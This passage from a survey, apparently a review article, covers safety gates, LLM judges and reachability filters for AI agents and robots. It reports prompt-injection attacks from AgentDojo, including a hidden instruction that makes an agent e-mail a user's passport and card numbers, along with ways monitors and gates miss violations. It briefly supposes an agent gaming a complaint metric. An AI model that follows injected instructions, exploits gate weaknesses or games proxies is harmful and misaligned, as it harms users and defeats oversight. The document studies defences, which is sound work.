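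The question becomes decidable if counters only grow and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. With a limit of €500 in whole euros, all totals above 500 are equivalent, so an analyser needs to consider only 502 values. It can also consider just one recipient, because payments to one don't affect another's total. The analysis is then in PSPACE, so it may still take exponential time. This restricted language covers spending limits, quotas, requiring login before access and forbidding sending after revocation. Each day has its own counter, so no counter needs resetting, but the gate needs a reliable clock.

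Small additions can make the problem undecidable again. For example, if rules may compare two counters, the difference between them can go down even though neither counter does.

### Missed violations and false blocks

A judge's score separates violations from acceptable actions only imperfectly. Suppose a judge gives e-mails one of three scores, in these proportions:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of acceptable e-mails |
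| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 60% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring e-mails misses 40% of violations and blocks 10% of acceptable e-mails. If it also blocks medium-scoring e-mails, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 30% of acceptable ones. To miss only 5% of violations, it also has to block half of the low-scoring e-mails at random, and it then blocks 65% of acceptable e-mails.

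If violations and acceptable e-mails are equally common, blocking e-mails with high scores catches six violations for each acceptable e-mail blocked. The ratio is 1.5 for medium scores and 1/7 for low ones. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that blocking in order of this ratio, highest first, gives the fewest false blocks for any given miss rate. Ray applies their result to gates. It covers any wrapper around a judge, such as an extra rule or a second model, if the wrapper has only the same information.

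New information can improve the trade-off. For example, the gate could find out whether the recipient already has the data. A better judge can also give more informative scores from the same e-mails, but only up to a limit set by their text.

### Calibrating 23 judges

An operator can set the threshold from examples of known violations, as Ray does with conformal calibration. For n violations and a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the violations' scores, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. The gate blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. If k is zero, it blocks every action.

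Ray tested 23 judges on texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in files and messages to hijack an agent. The judges scored 97 user instructions, which counted as acceptable, and 35 attacker goals, which counted as violations. The chance that a random violation scored higher than a random acceptable instruction ranged from 66% to 86%. Ray repeatedly split the examples in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other.

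With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because each half contained only 17 or 18 violations and k was therefore zero whatever the scores were. With a target of 10%, k was one, and the gate had to block everything that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring violation. At that target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. With a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the data don't show that it met the target.

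Nineteen violations would have been enough for a 5% target, but k would have been one, as it was for the 10% target, so false blocks would probably have been about as common. Longer tasks need more examples. To keep the risk over ten calls below 5%, this method needs a miss rate of 0.5% per call, and therefore at least 199 violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the target by the number of calls, but it needs complete tasks that resemble those the agent will face.

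The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, and it assumes that violations during use resemble those in the sample. Text written to mislead the judge breaks this assumption.

These results probably understate the judges' performance, because the judges had only the instruction, not its source, and an attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations at the 10% target and blocked only 3% of acceptable calls.

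Ray also tested directly whether judges use the source of an instruction. Each of 123 tool calls appeared twice with identical text, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from an untrusted tool output. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the untrusted version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. A half-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in every pair.

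### What happens after a block

An agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else, so the gate changes which actions it has to judge next. Ray ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks with hidden attacks, without a gate and with two different ones:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
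| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, this judge still blocked 85% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge used a higher threshold, and its effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance.

Ray reran 389 of the tasks and compared the outcomes one by one. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking an action can steer an agent into an attack that would otherwise have failed. But some of these cases may be due to random variation, since 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded against the ungated agent in the original run and 38 in the rerun.

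Logs recorded without a gate can't show such effects, as Ray proves with two imaginary systems. In both, the agent proposes two actions and the judge gives every action the same score. The first action is a violation in, say, 20% of tasks. If the first action goes ahead, the second is always acceptable, so the two systems produce identical logs without a gate. If a gate blocks the first action, the agent in system A proposes something acceptable next, while the agent in system B proposes a new violation half the time.

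A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first action in both systems. In system A it can then allow the second action, so it blocks an average of 0.8 acceptable actions per task. In system B it has to block the second action too, which raises the average to 1.3. An operator cannot determine from the ungated logs and scores which system they have.

The guarantees of sound filters and of Baheri and Wei's gate hold however the agent reacts to a block, but they don't cover how much work the agent will get done. With a fallible judge, each block gives the agent another chance to get a violation through. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each violation and the agent tries ten versions of a violation, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

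A gate can partly make up for this by keeping a record of what it has blocked. Ray found the exact solution to a small model in which a new proposal after a block is much more likely to be a violation if the blocked proposal had a high score. At a 5% risk per task, a gate that kept this record blocked 0.55 acceptable actions on average, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold.

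### Turning written policies into checks

Many rules that people write in ordinary language don't need a judge. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for AI agents. Software can observe whether an agent follows 83% of the 1,361 rules in these files, for example by checking commands or the contents of files. The other 17% concern only the agent's reasoning, communication or style.

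However, only 26.4% of these observable rules, about 22% of all the rules, spell out everything a program needs to enforce them. "Never push to main directly" does, but "run the full test suite before committing" requires knowing which command runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details and has the operating system enforce the result. The agent can't weaken rules loaded before it starts, but it may make mistakes in the rules it fills in itself. The rules counted here are mostly about writing software, so the proportions may differ for rules about harm.

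Customer service is a closer test, because companies there already have written policies. In the airline tasks of the benchmark τ²-bench, the booking software lets an agent make changes to bookings that the airline's policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four checks by hand in *Reason Less, Verify More*, and the share of tasks that a GPT-4o mini agent completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from a check on whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. That check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another was right only 5% of the time.

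*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this work. People write a list of conditions that a program can evaluate, such as "the ticket is basic economy". A language model then reads the policy and matches its clauses to conditions and tools. It does this five times, and *NOMOS* keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the attempts. The gate uses no language model while the agent works, and each decision takes a few microseconds.

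The language model often produced rules that could not work. Software found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for an online shop. For example, one rule blocked every tool, including the tools for logging in, until the customer had logged in. Yu and colleagues' software repairs or rejects such rules by comparing them with the list of tools and their arguments. In a test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

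With the repaired rules, violations fell sharply:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that engineers can turn much of the semantic problem into exact checks. The benchmark's creators wrote both policies, and Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The agent also completed about as many tasks as before, or more. But those rules cover only 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses, so the percentages don't measure compliance with either policy as a whole.

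The gate never enforces a clause that the language model overlooks. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly describes its own rules for tool calls as an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete.

A rule can also be enforced exactly as written but fail to match the policy it came from. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the language model translated this into a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old transcripts. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. Replaying transcripts did not reveal a smaller error in the airline rules, which blocked some cabin upgrades that the policy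 allows for basic economy tickets.

Sometimes the policy is unclear, and someone has to choose an interpretation before a program can check the rule. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before any change, but a customer may say "yes" to a list of several changes. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the ungated agent's changes were violations, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covers the list.

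### Checking who named the recipient

Yu and colleagues also replaced a question about meaning with one about origin. Instead of judging whether a payment is legitimate, their gate checks whether the user named the recipient or has dealt with them before. They wrote short policies for the four groups of tasks in AgentDojo, which has none of its own, and compiled them in the same way. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

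| Tasks | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Completed, no gate | Completed, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The more often an agent needs to act on something it has read, the more legitimate actions the check on origin blocks. A user might ask it to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill itself. The gate blocks this payment for the same reason it would block one to an attacker's account. In Slack, such requests are the norm, for example to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The check on origin is stricter than the rule it stands in for, as is a ban on sending anything after reading a file.

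One way to reduce this problem is to have a language model answer narrow questions and leave the decision to fixed rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model fill in a short record for each action, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A solver checks in advance that the rules give an acceptable decision for every possible record. The proof doesn't cover mistakes the model makes in the record, so the gate still depends on a model that can be wrong, although the model has an easier question to answer.

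Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared enforcing such judgements with only showing the agent a record of its task. On the airline tasks, where a program can check most conditions, their gate raised a large agent's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from a conversation when an action was due, enforcing a model's judgement about this made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with the conversation alone.

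A check on origin can also let through the kind of message that Ray's rule about personal data should stop. In one of Yu and colleagues' travel tasks, the user asked the agent to send an e-mail to a particular address. A hidden instruction led the agent to send the user's passport and credit card numbers there as well. The gate allowed it because the user had named the address. To stop that e-mail while allowing the one the user wanted, the gate would have had to determine whether those numbers belonged in it.

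## Reachability in learned representations

For most of the filters and gates described so far, a person chose the facts that make up the state. A neural network can instead learn a state description from camera images or text. Engineers can then run the reachability recursion on the network's internal numbers, called a latent state. This has extended reachability analysis to systems with thousands of variables, but it has not produced a sound certificate for any of them.

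### Filtering a robot's actions from camera images

If a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets will spill even if the arm stops before any fall out. The bag is then in the same position as the car 35 metres from the wall, but equations for soft bags and loose sweets are hard to write. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a model learned from 1,300 recorded attempts. An encoder turns camera images into a latent state z, and a transition model f predicts the next latent state after an action. A classifier ℓ, trained on human-labelled images, is negative when sweets have spilled. The recursion is the same as for the car, with z in place of the true state and ℓ in place of h.

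For the bag, z consists of 98,304 numbers, so another network has to approximate V. That network learns from the transition model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets to train it.

Nakamura and colleagues checked the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives a reference solution. Their filter, which worked from images, marked about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. Its fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where avoiding it was possible, compared with 246 for a network that received the true state. In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, a controller that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end often spilled about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, all but one of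 the runs that spilled any sweets lost less than 5% of them.

The filter also depends on what its training recordings contain. When the car's recordings included no right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could save the car. That error is cautious, but recordings that lack a hazard could lead the filter to treat unsafe states as safe.

A classifier also gives a yes-or-no answer, which the margin h was meant to replace. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that with a classifier, V stays almost flat until failure is close, so a filter can't use it to compare the safety of different actions. They trained a smoother failure function and included the task controller's own actions when training V. On a real robot arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% to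 80%.

### Safety rules in plain language

A filter trained to prevent spills doesn't prevent anything else. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new failure set with an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* uses a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". In simulation, its filter received camera images, the sentence and the arm's own position:

| Task | Rule broken, no filter | Rule broken, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
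| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a block past named obstacles | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table around named obstacles | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 100% | 20% | 0% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks in a given order | 100% | 36% | 0% | 0% |

These failure rates are far too high for a safety device. Poor vision explains only part of them, because a filter given the objects' exact positions still allowed collisions in 46% of block-moving runs and 48% of wiping runs.

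The failure function for training came from distances in the simulator. The researchers also tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise violations from images instead. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of violations, and four models detected fewer than 2%.

### A language model's activations as the state

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applied the method to text. A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. Karnik and Bansal define the system's state as the activation at layer 20 for the latest token, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7b. This state leaves out the intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model needs to continue a text exactly and which grow in number with the text. Generating the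 next token moves the system to its next state. Karnik and Bansal assume the model always picks the most likely token, so the dynamics have no randomness.

The failure function, h, comes from an existing classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The classifier estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and h is 0.5 minus this probability. V is the lowest value h will reach by the end of the response. If the probabilities after three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, h is 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, so V is already −0.2 at the first token. Karnik and Bansal trained a network to predict V from the activations in recorded responses, working backwards from the last token with a slight discount. A negative V means the text will become offensive if nobody intervenes, whereas for the car it meant that no intervention could prevent the crash.

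The monitor was tested on five open models, from Qwen2-1.5B to gpt-oss-20b. On Llama2-7b, it caught 98.5% of offensive responses and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. On one test set, about 14% of this model's responses were offensive. At that rate, about 60% of the flags would be false alarms. The first correct warning came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model.

The monitor can also steer the text. When V is too low, the software tries random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest V. With steering, between 54% and 85% of the prompts that had led to offensive responses gave inoffensive ones. However, the same classifier defined failure and scored the results, so the experiment shows only that steering improves that classifier's score. In one case, the steered model replaced a passage about rape with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm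 snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their tests don't cover other harms, such as misinformation or encouraging self-harm.

### The five inputs

Learning replaces most of the five inputs that a certificate rests on:

| Input | Arm and bag | Arm with rules in plain language | Text generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Learned from images | Activations of a pretrained robot model | Activation for the latest token |
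| Dynamics | Learned | Simulator | Recorded responses of the language model |
| Disturbance bound | None | None | None |
| Failure set | Learned from labelled images | Exact distances in the simulator | Classifier trained on tweets |
| Fallback | Learned | Learned | Random changes, ranked by the learned V |
| Bound on the learned parts' errors | None | None | None |

V is also learned in all three cases. Because the network only estimates V, the 98,304 numbers for the bag can't be compared with the six-variable record for sound certificates.

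For text, the latest activation is an incomplete description of the state. The next token also depends on the stored results for earlier tokens, and the classifier reads the whole text. Two texts with the same latest activation could therefore continue differently, and solving for V exactly would not fix this.

Some later work bounds part of the error. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Its filter then uses the lowest V within a radius based on recent prediction errors. The paper proves a coverage guarantee for this radius, but this guarantee doesn't bound the errors in V.

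### Dangers that the representation leaves out

Suppose a robot's camera shows where the robot is but not how hot its battery is. The robot stands still, and its safety margin is 1 minus the battery's excess heat, which starts at 0.01 and doubles every second. After seven seconds the excess is 1.28 and the margin is −0.28, so the robot is unsafe. A second robot with no excess heat produces the same images and stays safe. A monitor that uses only these images can't distinguish the two robots, and a learned model that predicts the images perfectly gives no warning.

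Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that no certificate exists for a system of this kind. They also show when a certificate can survive missing information. If the hidden quantity stays within limits, the true margin h satisfies

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

Here φ(z) is the margin that the filter computes from the latent state. It must not exceed the true margin at a chosen reference state. D(z) is the most by which the true margin can fall below its reference value among reachable states with the same z. If excess heat could never rise more than 0.2 above the reference, an extra margin of 0.2 would cover this difference. Errors in the learned dynamics require a further margin. A sound certificate on a learned representation is possible in principle, but bounding both extra margins requires the true state, which the representation was supposed to make unnecessary.

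A network can also discard information that its camera does provide. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, had a simulated ball cross a maze with a block in a random place. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and measured the overlap, which is the share of safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share to stop every unsafe action in the data. They then trained a finer filter on each representation and set its threshold so that it should miss at most 2% of unsafe actions:

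| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Missed hazards, among those due to the block | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to predict what happens next | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Same, with safety labels added | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter in the first row made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the network's training didn't require it to retain the block's position. The filter met its 2% target over all hazards but missed 15.3% of those caused by the block, a weakness that the overall statistical guarantee doesn't reveal. The guarantee also applies only to random actions like those in the training data, not to actions that a planner proposes.

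### Auditing a representation before training a filter

In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) calculate whether any rule that uses a given representation could do as well as one that uses the full state. In their experiments, a controller decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist. The controller receives the policy text and two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations using relatively few active features. Two people rated the responses, and Li and Shen converted the ratings into losses from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

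Two of the requests fall under the same policy, and both features are off for each:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

With full information, the controller would assist with the first request and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.05. With identical inputs, it has to treat them alike. Its best choice is then to decline both, which raises the average loss by 0.2625, to 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration after seeing the data. Over all 96 situations in their main test, the increase was 0.117 for one autoencoder and 0.108 for another.

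A better solver cannot remove this gap. Training for longer, using a larger network or computing V exactly can change which choice goes with each input, but the calculation already assumes the best choice for every input. Other losses depend on the solver. In a test on Qwen2.5 with 16 features and no policy text, missing information caused a loss of 0.060, a restriction to simple rules added 0.047, and imperfect training added 0.022. Only the last two could shrink without changing the representation.

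A richer representation or a better choice of features might remove the gap. Two on/off features can distinguish four cases, enough to record which of three responses is best, but the features in the test encoded other distinctions. When Li and Shen allowed up to 64 features, many gaps disappeared. But with enough features, every situation in the test can have its own code, and a rule can memorise the best response to each. A gap of zero therefore gives no guarantee for new situations.

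For the same reason, the audit doesn't show that Karnik and Bansal's activations lack the necessary information. The activations consist of thousands of continuous numbers, so almost any two situations in a finite test would have different activations, and the measured gap would be zero. The gaps are also exact only for the recorded responses and ratings, and the ratings measure quality as well as safety.

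### Harmful text and harmful consequences

A language model's activations depend only on the model and its input, so even a richer representation of them can't supply facts about the world that the model has never received. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and nothing in its transcript shows whether a backup exists. The activations are the same in every layer whether or not there is a backup, so a filter that uses them can't tell a reversible deletion from an irreversible one. The agent could find out by running a command that lists the backups.

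Inoffensive text can also cause harm. A polite e-mail containing someone's passport number could pass an offensive-language classifier, whereas a rude draft is harmless if nobody sends it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore define failure by what happens in the world. They trained a small language model as a filter for agents that steer a simulated car or manage a shopping cart. For the car, the failure function is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for the cart it is the budget minus the total price.

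The driving filter received only a written description of the scene, but this included the distances to obstacles and road edges, which were most of what it needed. Even so, the filter detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback then failed to recover. When the fallback drove the car, 18.8% of runs failed, compared with 13.2% for a fallback trained on the true state and 59.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. In the shopping task, the filter kept the cart within budget in seven of eight tests, the same as GPT-4o without special training.

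Training such a filter requires a simulator that computes the consequences of each action. One is easy to build when the consequence is the total price of a shopping cart, but Pandya and colleagues call it an open challenge to build one for many tasks that agents perform.

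## Actions whose effects run through people and institutions

The consequences of an e-mail, a payment or a piece of advice are hard to simulate because the harm depends on what somebody does next. In the recursion, that person's response is a disturbance, as wind is for a car. Engineers can measure how hard the wind blows on a given road, but they don't have the comparable figure that a certificate needs for how a customer, a journalist or a court might respond to a message.

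### Bounds that are useless or wrong

Suppose a disturbance can weaken the car's brakes by up to w m/s². In the worst case the car slows at 5 − w m/s², so it needs v²/(2(5 − w)) metres to stop from speed v:

| Assumed w (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed limit 50 metres from the wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 m | 22.4 m/s |
| 1 | 50 m | 20 m/s |
| 2 | 67 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 4 | 200 m | 10 m/s |
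| 5 | The car may never stop | 0 m/s |

At w = 5 the brakes may not work at all, so no moving state is safe. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only a parked car. A bound that is too narrow makes the certificate false. If the engineer assumes w = 1 and the true figure is 2, the filter allows almost 20 m/s at 50 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 10 m/s with its brakes fully on.

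Bajcsy and Fisac treat people in the same way. Their filter uses a set of actions that the person might take, given what the AI knows about the situation, and guards against the worst of them. The designer decides how wide to make this set. In their example of the child and the microwave, the choice determines what the chatbot may say:

| Assumption about the child | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" |
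| --- | --- | --- |
| May do anything | Blocked | Blocked |
| Never does anything the child knows to be dangerous | Blocked | Allowed |
| Always picks a suitable bowl | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the first assumption, even silence is unsafe, since the child might microwave a metal bowl without advice. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest the second assumption as one possible bound, which lets the chatbot help but is wrong about a child who wants to see the sparks.

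Designers of aircraft collision avoidance have an easier task because they can assume limits on each plane's thrust and angle of attack, which hold whatever the other pilot intends. People's behavior usually has no such physical limit. Bajcsy and Fisac reported in 2024 that rigidly pessimistic assumptions make automated systems too cautious even in ordinary situations. Researchers had tried to learn narrower bounds from data, but finding bounds that hold in new contexts was still an open problem.

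An operator can sometimes create a limit. If an agent pays with a prepaid card that holds €500, it can lose at most €500 on the card, even if a fraudster deceives it. This bound is both true and narrow because the bank enforces it. But it covers only money, and a €20 payment to a clinic could still reveal a patient's illness to someone who sees the statement.

### When people adapt to the agent

Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure. If conditions stay the same, this gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below three per million miles. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that human drivers who get used to such cars may become more aggressive around them. The test results would then no longer apply, even though the car itself had not changed.

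The same problem affects the gate that Baheri and Wei built from logs, since they assume that the environment responds the same way whichever model the agent uses. For example, an agent might refund any claim of up to €40 without checking it. If 1% of claims in the logs are false, the company expects to lose at most €400 per thousand claims. Once customers learn about the rule, the share of false claims might rise to 20% and the loss to €8,000. Collecting more logs from before customers learned about the rule would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

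A worst-case bound does not depend on how often people cheat. If the company assumes that every claim may be false, its loss is at most €40,000 per thousand claims, both before and after customers adapt. Bajcsy and Fisac count this as a strength of their approach, because the filter covers all the behaviours in its set without estimating how likely each one is. Adaptation breaks the bound only when people do something outside the set, as would happen if customers discovered that the agent also accepts claims in other people's names and refunds the same purchase several times.

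Institutions can change the rules as well as their behaviour. A court ruling may make a routine type of e-mail illegal, and a filter that approved such e-mails before the ruling will still approve them afterwards.

### When halting does harm

Halting is not always a safe fallback. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be unsafe. The car needs a backup that brings it to a safe state.

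Stopping can also be unsafe for agents that deal with people. If an agent stops halfway through paying salaries, the staff it hasn't paid may miss their rent. If it stops replying to someone who has just mentioned suicide, that may be the most dangerous response available.

This directly affects a certificate like Baheri and Wei's, which assigns halting a risk of zero. Suppose halting instead harms someone with probability c. Their bound covers the worst action the gate permits, so if the gate always permits halting, the certified risk can't be lower than c. If c is 10%, the gate can't meet a 5% limit, however good its predicates are or however many logs it has.

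A better fallback may exist. For the salaries, it could be a simple program that completes the payments from a list the company has already approved. For the conversation, it could be a transfer to a counsellor, but then the certificate depends on whether a counsellor is on duty whenever one is needed, including at night.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. This shortens the period that a proof about the system's outputs has to cover. But the effects of those outputs can last much longer, because people can keep reading and forwarding an e-mail after the agent that sent it has shut down.

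### When the variables are in dispute

A certificate for the car needs two variables, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac define failure for a person as the violation of a critical need, which includes financial ruin, social exclusion and psychological harm as well as injury. A designer can write general rules for some of these needs or rely on a model's common sense. Other needs differ from person to person. A user may mention an allergy, or the system may have to infer from someone's reactions that a topic distresses them.

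To test whether a model has the necessary common sense, Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to make popcorn in a microwave. GPT-4 warned that the bowl might be unsuitable and also raised trapped steam and the cooking time. These are all possible hazards, but a filter that treated every such warning as a failure would block most cooking advice.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about whether some cases count. One could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

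Designers can measure a proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints. The proxy may work well until an agent starts optimising it. An agent rewarded for fewer complaints could solve customers' problems or make the complaints page harder to find. A proof that complaints stay below a limit would hold in both cases.

### How well anyone can predict people

Older evidence suggests that individual lives can't be modeled precisely. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. The data included thousands of variables collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did almost as well.

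The data may have left out facts that mattered, but some outcomes are hard to predict even with good data. In an earlier experiment, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 little-known songs and download the ones they liked. They split some of the listeners into eight groups and showed each group only its own download counts. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The groups heard the same songs and had similar listeners, so the difference came from which songs happened to get early downloads.

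Travis Martin and colleagues found something similar on Twitter in 2016. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread, and they concluded that even unlimited data would leave predictions well short of perfect.

A certificate needs such predictions only when some of the possible outcomes are failures. If safety doesn't depend on which song wins, a filter can allow all 48 outcomes.

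AI forecasters have since become much better at questions about politics, business and world events. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would be a tie:

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
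| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places, but bots took four of the top ten, up from one in the spring.

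The Forecasting Research Institute also reported in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but changed his mind a year later. By then, according to his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament for people and bots.

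### Why an accurate forecast is not a bound

These scores measure skill by comparing forecasters with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that this is the only way to do it, because a success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were. A bot that ties with a professional may be right about nearly everything, or both may be wrong about the same things. The scores therefore don't show how large the bot's error can be, which is the information a filter requires.

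As with learned value functions, a forecaster can have a very low average error and still be wrong in the one case that matters. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 e-mails would each lead to a lawsuit. One forecaster gives every e-mail a 1% chance of doing so. Another gives nine of those ten a 100% chance and every other e-mail, including the tenth, 0%. The second forecaster's mean squared error, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is about ten times lower. But a filter that treated its forecast as an upper bound on the risk would send the tenth harmful e-mail.

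Tournament forecasters also predict what will happen, whereas a filter needs predictions of what would happen if the agent acted. If the filter blocks an e-mail, nobody finds out how the recipient would have responded, so nobody can score the forecast. The forecaster's record then covers only the actions that the filter allowed. To check forecasts about the others, an operator would have to let some apparently dangerous actions go ahead.

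Forecasts can still help to choose a bound. For example, a filter might guard against all of a recipient's responses except a few very unlikely ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for how much such omissions can weaken a proof. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this minimum is 99% for ten e-mails and 37% for a thousand.

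Someone also has to show that ε is at most 0.1%. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 comparable e-mails with no excluded responses, and the result would hold only until people's behaviour changed.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and their co-authors acknowledge much of this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They propose listing possible behaviours for each person and verifying the system against all of them. This set of behaviours is a disturbance bound, and its width matters as much as that of any other.

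They also rank world models by rigour, on a scale that runs from having no explicit model to proving safety for every possible world. One system can combine several levels. Engineers might achieve the highest level for its sensors, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect such rigour for social phenomena.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee becomes weaker accordingly.
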